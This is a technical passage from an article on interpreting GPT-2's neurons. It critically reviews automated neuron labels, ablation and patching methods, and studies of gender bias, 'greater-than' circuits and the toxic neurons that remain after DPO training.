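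Bills and colleagues also tested whether neurons were the wrong thing to label. They searched for directions in activation space that GPT-4 could explain, adjusting each direction to fit the simulated activations more closely. In layer 10, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. The comparison is biased towards the directions because the search optimised the score itself, and it may have found the directions that are easiest to describe instead of the ones the model uses most. Still, the result shows that GPT-4's limitations don't fully account for the neurons' low scores.

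OpenAI warns that the explanations describe only a correlation with the input text. A neuron that fires on full stops, for example, might help to capitalise the next word or might count sentences. Even a high-scoring explanation could fail on unfamiliar text.

The data were also affected by a bug. According to the project's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the team ran the GPT-2 models with a slightly different version of the GELU. For GPT-2 Small, the median error in the activations was 0.009, and one in a thousand was off by more than 0.17. Errors of this size hardly matter for a neuron's strongest activations, but they could matter for weak ones. OpenAI also used a somewhat different labelling method for GPT-2 Small, so the scores for Small and XL aren't directly comparable.

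### Clusters of explanations

OpenAI published clusters of neurons along with the labels. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Willison quotes the team as saying that it turned each explanation into a vector with a text-embedding model, clustered those vectors, and had GPT-4 name each cluster. The clusters are easy to misread because the neurons' activations and weights played no direct part in this step.

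A neuron in layer 3 and another in layer 40 can share a cluster because GPT-4 described both as responding to years. They may fire on different years, write opposite vectors to the residual stream and have no connection to each other. Two neurons that always fire together can also be in different clusters if GPT-4 labelled one "dates" and the other "historical events". Errors also add up, because the cluster's name summarises labels that mostly scored poorly.

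These clusters are still convenient for finding candidates. To check whether the candidates belong together, one can correlate their activations or compare their output vectors, as in the previous two sections.

### An audit of the best explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, randomly sampled 300 neurons from those with a score of at least 0.8 and tested each for two kinds of error. They had GPT-3.5 write 20 words or phrases that fit the neuron's explanation and put them into sentences, then tested whether the neuron fired on them. They checked these sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the rest. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron did fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the explanation.

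Precision is the share of fitting phrases on which the neuron fires, and it averaged 0.64. Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that fit the explanation, and it averaged 0.50. So even for the top 0.6% of neurons, about a third of the predicted activations didn't happen, and the explanation missed half of those that did. Some of the errors are striking:

| Explanation | Fires on | Doesn't fire on | Also fires in a sentence about |
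|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | Wednesday | Thursday | Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence |
| Four-digit years | 1959 | 2003 | Revamping a website |
| Colours | Violet, pink | Magenta | Opening a bakery |

The test is somewhat strict because it counts any activation above zero as firing. A neuron that responds strongly to years and very weakly to many other words would have poor recall, even though "years" describes most of what it contributes. But the zero threshold doesn't account for a neuron labelled "years" that fails to activate on 2003.

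Huang and colleagues also show how such explanations can get high scores. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The five top texts will all contain "2000", so the error shows up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%, so the label will nearly always get a perfect score even though half of its predictions are wrong.

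For anyone working with clusters, the most useful experiment is one on groups. The team trained a simple linear classifier to recognise the labelled concept from the activations of several neurons. They compared neurons with similar explanations with random neurons from a layer. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| Neurons in the group | Similar explanations | Random neurons |
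|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

A classifier can detect a concept using almost any 16 neurons, so the labels hardly matter for groups of that size. An F1 of 0.73 for detecting years with a "years" cluster means little without the score for a random group of the same size.

The audit also tested causal effect. In one example, the model completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. The experimenter saves a neuron's activation from that run and inserts it while the model processes "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran such experiments on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and locations, swapping anything from 1% to 100% of a layer's neurons. They chose the neurons by GPT-4's explanations, at random, or by how closely the neurons' activations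 tracked the concept in the test inputs.

The neurons chosen by explanation did better than random ones only for numbers, and even there they did far worse than those chosen by activation. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by activation accounted for 80% of the causal effect, so some groups do matter, but 20% of a layer in GPT-2 XL is 1,280 neurons. The team found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

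This comparison is weaker evidence against the explanations than it looks. Only about 4% of the explanations concern locations and 0.3% concern times, so a group of 6% or more of a layer will usually have to include neurons with unrelated labels, which pulls the result towards the random baseline. The neurons chosen by activation also had an advantage, because the team picked them using the test inputs. Even so, similar explanations are not a good reason to expect neurons to work as a unit.

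Part of the trouble is that explanations in English can be vague. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" covers pasta, mozzarella or both. Huang and colleagues would prefer explanations in a formal language, such as programs. Gurnee and colleagues already take this approach with yes-or-no tests on tokens, which they score by variance reduction.

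### Better labels and better scores

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the Transluce paper mentioned above, applied an improved version of OpenAI's method to all 458,752 MLP neurons of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Neurons in this model can have strongly negative activations as well as positive ones, so each gets two descriptions.

The main improvement is to write many labels for each neuron and keep the best. A fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini proposes 25 descriptions, and a fine-tuned Llama model simulates activations from each. In one example with five candidates, the scores ranged from 0.01, for "specific terms related to technical information", to 0.86, for word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", so a single attempt could easily have missed the pattern. Labelling the whole model cost about $21,000, or under five cents per neuron.

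On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61, while those by a human expert on the team averaged 0.55 after about three attempts per neuron. Both averages are far higher than OpenAI's 0.151, but the two projects explained different models and used different texts and simulators. The simulator alone makes a large difference. When Choi and colleagues rescored the same descriptions with a Llama model that they hadn't fine-tuned for the task, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, but scores from different papers aren't directly comparable. The results also don't refute OpenAI's finding that scores fall as models grow, because that would require using one method on models of several sizes. However, scores fell up to layer 11 and then rose again, which differs from OpenAI's pattern across layers.

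Choi and colleagues scored each description on 20 top texts and only five random ones, so their scores are also a weak measure of precision. They noticed the problem when people used the descriptions, because some neurons labelled "bible" fired on text with no connection to the Bible.

Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for very little of its causal effect, and that weaker activations often come from quite different inputs. Their work isn't specific to GPT-2, but it suggests that a label based on the top 20 texts can be accurate and still miss most of what the neuron does. Human checks often have the same gap. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, CVPR 2026) reports that most crowd-sourced studies ask only whether a label fits the top examples, which measures recall on those examples but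 not precision.

Much of the recent work on scoring concerns the features of sparse autoencoders rather than neurons, but the methods apply to both. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, from the open-source research group EleutherAI, introduces five new scoring techniques, one of which scores a label by the effects of intervening on the feature. EleutherAI estimates that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Its forum post, *Open Source Automated Interpretability*, includes a baseline that every such study should have, in which the scorer gets a random explanation.

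Another way to check a label is to have a language model write new text that fits it and see whether the neuron responds. Singh, Hsu and colleagues' SASC method, which Atkinson and Feucht also describe, does this and measures the rise in activation in standard deviations. The team first tested SASC on artificial units with known labels, and it recovered 88% of the labels. That figure may be too high, since the texts used to find the labels came from the same dataset as the units. The test is still useful because the correct labels for GPT-2's own neurons aren't known.

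These newer scores haven't displaced OpenAI's older procedure. In 2025, the *oai_token-act-pair* page on Neuronpedia, a widely used site for browsing model components, still offered a version adapted to newer models. Someone who looks up a neuron on the site may be reading the kind of label that Huang and colleagues tested.

### Checking a cluster's label

Testing the label "years" on the whole cluster of ten neurons requires a single number per token, such as the average activation after dividing each neuron's activation by its standard deviation. Without this scaling, one neuron with large activations can dominate the average. Testing each neuron separately is also useful, because the average can fit the label even if only seven of the neurons respond to years and the other three do something else.

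The label should predict the cluster's activation on documents that were not used to form the cluster or choose its name. Choosing the best of many labels inflates the score on the texts used for the choice. Choi and colleagues found only a small drop on new texts, about 0.04, but they had far more data than someone naming a cluster from one corpus. The score should also be compared with two baselines, the same label on ten random neurons and a random label on the cluster's own ten neurons.

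The second dataset should be a different kind of text, such as novels, code or scientific papers if the label comes from Wikipedia. The neurons might fire on years in biographies but on page numbers in reference lists, in which case the label "years" would be an illusion of the kind that Bolukbasi and colleagues describe.

A label also needs to be checked against a separate sample of weaker activations. Suppose that 95 of the group's 100 strongest firings are on years, but only 20% of the next 10,000 are. Years then make up 21% of all these firings. If the strong firings have an activation of 8 and the others 2, weighting by strength raises that share only to 23%. A researcher who reads only the top 100 will be confident in a label that covers less than a quarter of the group's activity. This check takes little work for GPT-2 XL, because OpenAI's released data include texts from several activation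 levels for every neuron.

Counter-examples are the best test of a label's precision. To test the label "years", a researcher could insert 1066, 1812, 1959 and 2003 into the same sentence and check whether the group fires on all of them, then try near misses such as "room 1970", "2,003 votes" and "flight 1812", on which it should not fire. Random text contains too few of these cases to be useful.

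Researchers can often narrow a label that fails, for example to "twentieth-century years in biographies". They then need to test the narrower label on new text too, because the failures that suggested it can't be used to test it.

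## Testing whether a group of neurons does its labelled job

A label that stays accurate on new text shows when the neurons fire, but GPT-2 might not use their output. To find out whether the model uses ten "years" neurons to predict years, researchers have to change the neurons' activations and see which predictions get worse. The result is easy to misread because damaging almost any part of a network makes it worse at something.

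### Measuring selectivity

A good test of the "years" group has four steps:

1. Measure the model's loss on tokens that are years, using text that played no part in choosing the neurons.
2. Measure the loss on other tokens. Some should be close to the target, such as months and page numbers, and others far from it, such as surnames and commas.
3. Ablate the group and measure both losses again.
4. Repeat step 3 with many random groups that have the same number of neurons in each layer and are about as active.

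Selectivity is then a difference of differences:

`selectivity = (T_group − O_group) − (T_random − O_random)`

T is the rise in loss on the target, and O is the average rise on the other tokens. Selectivity is T − O for the labelled group minus T − O for the random groups. In an invented example, ablating the labelled group raises the loss by 0.30 on years and 0.05 on other tokens, while ablating the random groups raises it by 0.04 on years and 0.05 on other tokens. The selectivity is 0.25 − (−0.01) = 0.26.

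The first subtraction removes general damage, and the second corrects for some predictions being easier to disrupt than others. If the random groups had raised the loss on years by 0.25 instead of 0.04, the selectivity would be only 0.05, and most of the apparent effect would come from years being easy to disrupt. Another labelled group is also a good control. If ablating the "years" group hurts predictions of years more than months, and ablating a "months" group does the reverse, then a difference in how easily the predictions are disrupted can't explain both results.

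The test needs many random groups to show how much they vary. If a labelled group is no different from 99 random ones, it has only a 1 in 100 chance of showing the largest gap between target and other tokens. The average over other tokens can also hide a wrong label. For example, an average rise of 0.05 might include no rise on commas and a rise of 0.30 on months, which would mean that the group handles dates and the label "years" is too narrow.

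### Zero ablation, mean ablation and activation patching

The result also depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 1.5, but is 2.5 after "The treaty was signed in", where a year may follow, and 1.2 after "The treaty was signed by", where a name is more likely.

| Method | New activation | Change | What the change removes |
|---|---|---|---|
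| Zero ablation | 0 | −2.5 | Everything the neuron adds |
| Mean ablation | 1.5 | −1.0 | Whatever sets this text apart from the average |
| Activation patching | 1.2 | −1.3 | The difference between the two prompts |

Zero ablation makes the largest change here, but 1.5 of the 2.5 is a constant background unrelated to years. A neuron that rarely fires has an average activation close to zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation give nearly the same result.

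Mean ablation preserves the neurons' average contribution, but that average depends on the text used to compute it. The method can also produce combinations of activations that never occur in the unmodified model. For example, suppose two neurons are each active half the time, and one has an activation of 1 whenever the other has 0. Setting both to their average of 0.5 gives the later layers an input they do not normally receive.

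Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The two prompts should differ in only one respect, so the method can precisely isolate how the model handles that difference, but it misses whatever the prompts have in common. A neuron that detects that the sentence is about history would have the same activation in both runs, so patching it would change nothing even if the model needs it to predict a year.

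### Gender bias

Several studies of GPT-2 started from one behaviour and searched for the neurons that affect it, without clustering neurons first. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) looked at gender bias in prompts such as "The nurse said that". In that example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the relative change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

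To measure the role of one neuron, the experiment kept the word "nurse" but gave the neuron the activation it has for "man". This is activation patching, and the relative change in the ratio is the neuron's indirect effect. The experiment used 2,873 prompts, made by combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions.

In GPT-2 Small, the average total effect was 112.3, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias comes from training. Vig and colleagues ranked the neurons by their individual effects and found that patching the top 4% together matched the effect of patching all of them. Of these neurons, 57% were in the word embeddings or the first hidden layer.

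The "neurons" here are coordinates of the hidden state that passes from layer to layer, not the hidden units of the MLP layers. This makes the concentration in early layers less informative than it looks. At the start of the model, the coordinates at "nurse" are little more than the embedding of that word, so patching them turns "nurse" partly into "man". The effect there would be large no matter where in the model GPT-2 connects professions with gender.

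Like Helm-Burger, Vig and colleagues saw vertical stripes in their plots, where a coordinate with the same index had a similar effect in several layers. They compared the number of stripes with the number after shuffling the indices, and found that chance explained fewer of them in the higher layers. They attribute the stripes to the residual connections, which carry each coordinate on to the next layer. This helps to explain Helm-Burger's odd vertical groups by making it more likely that they were also made of residual stream coordinates.

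The individual effects of neurons in GPT-2 Small add up to 4.0, far below their joint effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another, but much of this gap could come from how the effect is measured. Adding to the difference between two logits multiplies the ratio of their probabilities. So if 400 neurons each raise the ratio by 1%, their individual effects sum to 4.0 but their joint effect is 1.01⁴⁰⁰ − 1, or about 52, even if they don't interact. Measuring effects on the difference between the two logits would be a fairer test.

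None of this establishes selectivity, because the experiment compares only the pronouns. Changing "nurse" to "man" probably also makes the model less likely to mention hospitals, and the same coordinates could carry both kinds of information. A random set of coordinates in the trained model would have been a more useful control for selectivity than a model with random weights.

### Subject–verb agreement

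*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) applies the same method to grammar. Given "The athlete", the model should assign a higher probability to "confuses" than to "confuse". The researchers switched the subject between singular and plural and measured how much the ratio of the two verb forms' probabilities changed. They used six sentence structures with 300 prompts each. In some structures the verb directly follows its subject, and in others adverbs or a phrase like "behind the cars" come between them.

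Finlayson and colleagues then patched single neurons (again coordinates of the hidden state) and looked at the 5% with the largest effects in each layer. When the verb directly followed its subject, the effects grew towards the top of the model. When other words separated them, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. They conclude that GPT-2 has two distinct mechanisms for agreement.

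The architecture may account for part of this difference. In the last layer, the hidden state at a token affects only the prediction of the next token. If the team patched the neurons at the subject, as Vig and colleagues did at the profession, a last-layer neuron could affect a verb that comes immediately afterwards but not one three words later, whatever mechanism the model used. Patching at the token just before the verb in every structure would allow a fairer comparison.

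They also checked how much the top 5% of neurons overlapped between different structures. Two random selections of 5% would share about 5% of their members. In layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium, more grammatically similar structures had a larger overlap, which suggests groups of neurons with related functions. But they chose this layer because it best matched their expectations, so the pattern is probably weaker in other layers.

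In larger versions of GPT-2, the strongest neurons had smaller effects and the peaks spread over more layers. All of these results come from patching one neuron at a time, so the study identifies candidates for an agreement group without showing that they work together. Finlayson and colleagues recommend testing groups as a next step.

### A neuron for "an"

A group can be as small as a single neuron. In *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, Miller and Neo (2023) studied how the model chooses between "a" and "an" before it has produced the word that follows. They gave GPT-2 Large a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", and the model gave " an" a probability of 64% as the next token. For contrast, they replaced "apple" with "lemon", which makes the model prefer " a".

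They ran the lemon prompt and restored activations from the apple prompt. The score is the share of the original preference that comes back:

`recovery = (D_patched − D_lemon) / (D_apple − D_lemon)`

where D is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a". Restoring the whole MLP layer 31 recovered 49%. Restoring only neuron 892 in that layer recovered 50%, so on this prompt the other 5,119 neurons in the layer contributed nothing useful between them.

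One pair of prompts is limited evidence for a label. Miller and Neo also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. As the neuron's activation rose, " an" was more often the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The neuron's output vector also has a much larger inner product with " an" than any other neuron's. These checks support the label from both the input and the output side, and few of the clusters in this literature have both kinds of support.

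The large-scale check is still only a correlation, because it didn't involve removing the neuron on ordinary text to see whether predictions of " an" get worse more than predictions of other words. They might not get much worse, because some other neurons also have fairly large inner products with " an" and could produce the prediction instead. GPT-2 Large is also bad at predicting " an" in general. The token occurred about 12,000 times in the text, and the model made it the top prediction only 1,500 times.

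A search for similar neurons found one whose output vector stood out for " though". Its activation predicted " though" badly because the neuron also promotes " however". The wrong label came from looking at only one token, and a selectivity test that included " however" among the other tokens would have exposed the mistake.

### Neurons for "greater than"

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) is the most detailed study of a group. It tests GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any sensible continuation is a number above 32. The main measure is the total probability of the two-digit numbers above the start year's last two digits, minus the total probability of the rest. GPT-2 Small does the task well, scoring 81.7% on 10,000 sentences.

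They used path patching to find the parts responsible. This version of activation patching changes what one component sends to another and leaves its other connections alone. In the contrast prompts, the start year ended in "01", so a component that normally pushes the prediction above 32 would push it only above 01, and the score would drop. For example, they patched only the direct path from MLP layer 10 to the logits, so that layer 11's response to the change couldn't affect the result.

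Path patching identified a circuit made up of the last four MLP layers and a few attention heads. The heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLP layers make numbers above it more likely. When only this circuit received the real start year and most of the rest of the model received "01", GPT-2 kept about 89% of its score. When the circuit received "01" and the rest received the real year, the score fell to −36.6%, which means the model put more probability on wrong years than on right ones. Other circuits of similar size and location did well only to the extent that they overlapped with this one.

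Hanna and colleagues then patched each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP layer 10 separately. Most had almost no effect. None of the important ones computes "greater than" by itself, and none could. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a higher activation only makes the same pattern of raised and lowered years stronger, whereas the correct pattern changes with the start year. Several neurons together can move the cut-off, as two invented ones show:

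| | Effect on 20 | Effect on 40 | Effect on 60 | Effect on 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron B | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Start year 30 (only A fires) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Start year 70 (both fire) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ten most important real neurons do something like this. Their summed effect on the logits roughly approximates "greater than", and adding more neurons makes it sharper. This is one of the best arguments for treating groups of neurons as units, because here only the group performs the function. A method that clusters neurons by the tokens they promote could easily put A and B in different clusters, since one raises 40 and 60 and the other lowers them.

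The neurons' effect on the year task is better established than their label, "greater than". Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 should predict a number below 32, but it uses the same circuit and predicts one above it. The circuit works correctly on prices that range "from $1732 to $17". "Continue with a larger number" therefore describes it better than "greater than". However, these tests concern the whole circuit, and Hanna and colleagues chose the ten neurons for their effect on the year task. It is still unknown how much ablating those ten would harm other predictions, or how they would compare with ten random neurons that are equally active.

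*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, revisits the task with learned features instead of neurons. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small. This separate network imitates the MLP layers using a few of its 589,824 features at a time. The team picked the features that most influenced the prediction for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and then measured which years each feature promotes for about 100 different start years.

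The results only partly resemble the earlier ones. Some features promote large numbers almost regardless of the start year. Others respond to a narrow range of start years. One contributes only when the start year is 11, which looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. One influential feature promotes small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire describes the results as less clean than those of Hanna and colleagues.

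Choosing the features from a single prompt probably made them look more specialised, since a start year of 11 favours features for low numbers. The team also hand-picked the features it discusses, and it calculated their effects on the logits without removing them from the model. The replication therefore shows that another method breaks the computation into different pieces, but it doesn't test whether GPT-2 depends on the neurons that Hanna and colleagues found.

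### Toxic neurons that training leaves in place

Even if a group of neurons strongly affects a behaviour, the behaviour may not depend mainly on them. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied toxic language in GPT-2 Medium. They trained a linear classifier that recognised toxic comments from the last layer's residual stream with 94% accuracy. The classifier's weights give a "toxic" direction, and the researchers looked for MLP neurons whose output vectors point the same way. One neuron in layer 19 promotes swear words, and one in layer 12 promotes words like "delusional" and "arrogant".

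Lee and colleagues then subtracted the output vector of the layer 19 neuron from the last layer's residual stream while the model continued 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305. They also checked for general damage using Wikipedia text. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose from 21.7 to 23.3, so the loss rose by about 0.07. The overlap between the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real ones hardly changed.

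This is better evidence than a test that measures no other behaviours, but it lacks a comparison with a random vector of the same size. Unlike ablating the neuron, the subtraction removes the same amount at every token, even where the neuron wasn't active. It therefore tests the direction and gives little evidence of how much this neuron normally contributes.

In the second half of the study, Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that shows the model pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the toxic output vectors were almost exactly the same as before. The score fell because the neurons fired less, since small changes in earlier layers had moved their input away from the region that activates them. The trained model could still produce toxic text if those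 neurons became active again.

The changes were small because the training spread them over a very large number of neurons. Most neurons are nearly inactive at any moment, with a slightly negative activation. If 10,000 of them have an activation of −0.1 and training moves each output vector by −0.001 in some direction, the residual stream shifts by +1 in that direction. (The numbers are invented, but Lee and colleagues did find that most of the output vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift they produced.)

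Lee and colleagues explained the drop in toxicity by the lower activations of the toxic neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the drop that accounts for. They took the original GPT-2 Medium and set only the toxic neurons to their average activations in the DPO-trained version. These are the figures from the June 2025 version of the paper, which uses a different toxicity score from that of Lee and colleagues:

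| Change to GPT-2 Medium | Toxicity | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0% |
| 59 neurons that promote toxic tokens | 0.479 | 20% |
| 256 neurons closest to the toxic direction | 0.465 | 24% |
| About 57,500 neurons in four groups | 0.139 | 121% |
| DPO training | 0.210 | 100% |

In three larger models, the 256 closest neurons accounted for between 2.5% and 16.5% of the effect. The toxic neurons are therefore only a small part of the explanation, though they matter far more than their number suggests, at least in GPT-2 Medium, where 0.26% of the neurons produce 24% of the effect. Both papers are partly right. Saying that the toxic neurons are responsible overstates their role, but saying that toxicity is everywhere ignores how much these few neurons contribute.

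The four large groups are less of a discovery than they appear. Yang and colleagues sorted neurons by whether their output vectors point towards or away from the toxic direction and whether their activations are positive or negative. They included only neurons whose contribution became less toxic during training. These make up 58% of the model's neurons, which is too many to be a localised component in any useful sense. Changing all of them while leaving unchanged those whose contribution became more toxic will almost inevitably reduce toxicity, and can easily reduce it more than DPO did.

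Fixing over half of the neurons at constant values should badly damage GPT-2, yet the loss on Wikipedia text stayed at 3.08. The code may have added the average shift to each activation instead of replacing it. Setting the same neurons to their averages in the original model would separate the effect of DPO from the effect of freezing the neurons.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) looked for MLP neurons in BERT that express particular facts, such as the capital of a country, and called them knowledge neurons. Suppressing these neurons made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

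Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, showed that the same kind of editing also works on grammatical patterns. They argue that the MLP weights store complex patterns of words, which influence whether the model states a fact but don't amount to knowledge of it. They dispute the label more than the effect. If neurons chosen for "Paris is the capital of France" only make the word "Paris" more likely in certain contexts, suppressing them will lower the model's score on that fact, just as suppressing stored knowledge would. To tell the two apart, a test also has to measure how suppression affects other questions about France and other sentences that end in "Paris".

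### When ablation hides a real function

The simplest reason why ablation can miss a group's real function is redundancy, as with the two neurons that can each produce "Paris". If ablating group A raises the loss on years by 0.02 and ablating group B raises it by 0.03, both look unimportant. Ablating them together might raise it by 0.40. The interaction is

`interaction = T_A+B − T_A − T_B`

or 0.35 in this invented case. A large positive value suggests that each group can stand in for the other. Testing all pairs of clusters quickly becomes expensive, but one can start with groups that promote the same tokens.

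Loss can also understate a neuron's effect when the model gives the correct token a probability near 1, because the loss then responds weakly to changes in the logits. Suppose only two tokens are possible and a neuron adds 2 to the logit of the correct one. If that token's logit is 7 higher than the other's before the neuron is removed, removing it raises the loss by 0.006. If the lead is only 1, removing the neuron raises the loss by 1.0, about 170 times as much. Tests that measure loss should therefore also record the change in logits.

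The third reason is self-repair, or the hydra effect. A later component that was inactive because the prediction was already strong might become active once the prediction weakens. Another that normally weakens overconfident predictions might now do so less. The final normalisation can also contribute, because it amplifies whatever remains after a long output vector is removed.

One can measure self-repair as the difference between an ablation's direct effect, with all later components held fixed, and its total effect. If a group directly adds 2.0 to the logit of "1970", but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.8, the rest of the model has made up the other 1.2. The direct effect is a better measure of what the group normally contributes, while the total effect is a better measure of what the model would lose without it. Path patching, as Hanna and colleagues used it, gives the direct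 effect.

Miller and Neo may have seen a related reaction. Restoring layer 31 in the lemon prompt recovered only half the preference for " an", although the residual stream's preference jumps so sharply after that layer that the layer appears to produce nearly all of it. They suggest that a later MLP layer may push the prediction back towards " a", but they didn't test this.

### When general damage looks like a function

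The opposite mistake is to infer a specific function from damage that affects everything. The first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small is an extreme case. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose comment Miller and Neo reproduce, says that ablating it destroys the model's performance. He guesses that later layers use the layer's output in place of the token embeddings. A researcher who ablated it and tested only years would correctly conclude that it is essential for years, but would miss that it is equally essential for commas.

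Measuring other behaviours catches this mistake, but a subtler version can pass the test. If a "years" cluster includes an entropy neuron, removing the cluster makes the model more confident about everything. This barely changes the loss on easy tokens, such as the "of" in "because of", and may even lower it slightly. But years are hard to predict, so the model will often be confidently wrong about them, and its loss on them will rise. Removing random groups without an entropy neuron would not have this effect, so the cluster would get a high selectivity score for years without having any special connection to them.

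The solution is to match the other tokens as well as the neurons. For each year in the test text, one can pick another kind of token, such as a surname, that the model originally gave about the same probability in a context where it was about equally uncertain. If the ablation worsens predictions of these surnames as much as predictions of years, the group affects confidence in general. One can also ablate the ten neurons one at a time to see whether a single neuron produces most of the effect, in which case the evidence supports the label only for that neuron.

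## A named group of neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer

In two 2026 preprints, Peter Balogh describes 27 neurons in layer 11, the last layer of GPT-2 Small, as a readable "routing program" that determines whether the layer corrects a prediction. He writes the program out as pseudocode in the second, *Darkness Visible*. He publishes enough numbers to check the two preprints against each other. Eight of the neurons have a striking firing pattern, but the evidence for the roles he gives them is much weaker.

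### Seven neurons that are usually on

Balogh first tried to approximate the nonlinear part of what an MLP layer computes with smooth polynomials, but they explained at most 6% of the variance in the most nonlinear layers. He then reduced every activation to on or off and looked at which neurons fire together.

In layer 11 he found seven neurons that are usually on (2, 1245, 1831, 2361, 2460, 2600 and 2928) and one, neuron 2123, that is on mainly when they are off. *Darkness Visible* gives three criteria for the seven. Each fires on more than 75% of tokens, fires at least ten times as readily on some classes of token as on others, and has an output vector similar to the layer's average output. Balogh calls the number of these neurons that are on the "consensus". These are his figures for about 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text:

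| Consensus neurons on | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 fires | Average length of MLP output | Perplexity | Rise in perplexity without the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 5.4 | 43.3% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | 12.2 | 31.6% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | 19.5 | 19.1% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | 49.3 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 39.5 | 10.1% |

None of 1,000 random groups of neurons matched this gradient. In a GPT-2 with untrained weights, the exception neuron's firing rate varied by less than two percentage points. The pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance, but random groups are a weak comparison for neurons selected from 3,072 because they showed it. Running the same search on scrambled activations would be a fairer test.

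Balogh also reports that neuron 2123 and the seven are "93–98% mutually exclusive". This sounds stronger than it is, because neuron 2123 fires on only 11.3% of tokens and so can't overlap much with any other neuron. If the figure is the share of tokens on which two neurons don't fire together, unrelated neurons with these firing rates would reach about 92%. By Balogh's counts, an average of two of the seven fire when neuron 2123 does, compared with five over all tokens.

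### An indicator that controls nothing

Balogh concludes that neuron 2123 is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it reflects the level of consensus but does not switch the other neurons on, although the pseudocode reads as though it does. When he set the neuron to zero, perplexity changed by less than 0.1% at every level of consensus. Forcing it on at high consensus made no measurable difference.

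Neuron 2123 cannot literally switch on other neurons in layer 11, because all the neurons in an MLP layer receive the same vector and act on it in parallel. Layer 11 is also the last layer, so the only later components the neuron could control are the final normalisation and the unembedding.

A shared input is enough to explain the pattern. Suppose the incoming vector has a component u that is 1 in some contexts and 0 in others. If neuron 2123 receives 2u − 1 and each of the seven other neurons receives 1 − 2u, then neuron 2123 is on exactly when the seven are off. We can then infer their states from the state of neuron 2123, but setting it to zero doesn't change them.

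For the last column of the table, Balogh removed the whole MLP at each level of consensus and found that the damage was about four times as large, in percentage terms, when none of the seven neurons were on. The number of neurons that are on therefore predicts how much the layer matters at a given token, but this doesn't show that the seven neurons, or the 27, are responsible for the layer's effect.

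### The 27 neurons and their ablations

To get from eight neurons to 27, Balogh took the tokens on which neuron 2123 fires strongly, which he calls exceptions, and sorted other neurons by how often they fire there. This gave 20 "exception" neurons, including neuron 2123 itself. He then set each group to zero:

| Group | Neurons | Role according to Balogh | Share of output length on exceptions | Change in perplexity |
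|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | Push towards common words such as "the" and "in" | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | Lower wrong candidates, repair split words | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | Respond to clause and paragraph boundaries | 4% | −0.3% |
| All exception neurons | 20 | | | +2.1% |
| Consensus | 7 | Each tracks a property of normal text | | Not reported |

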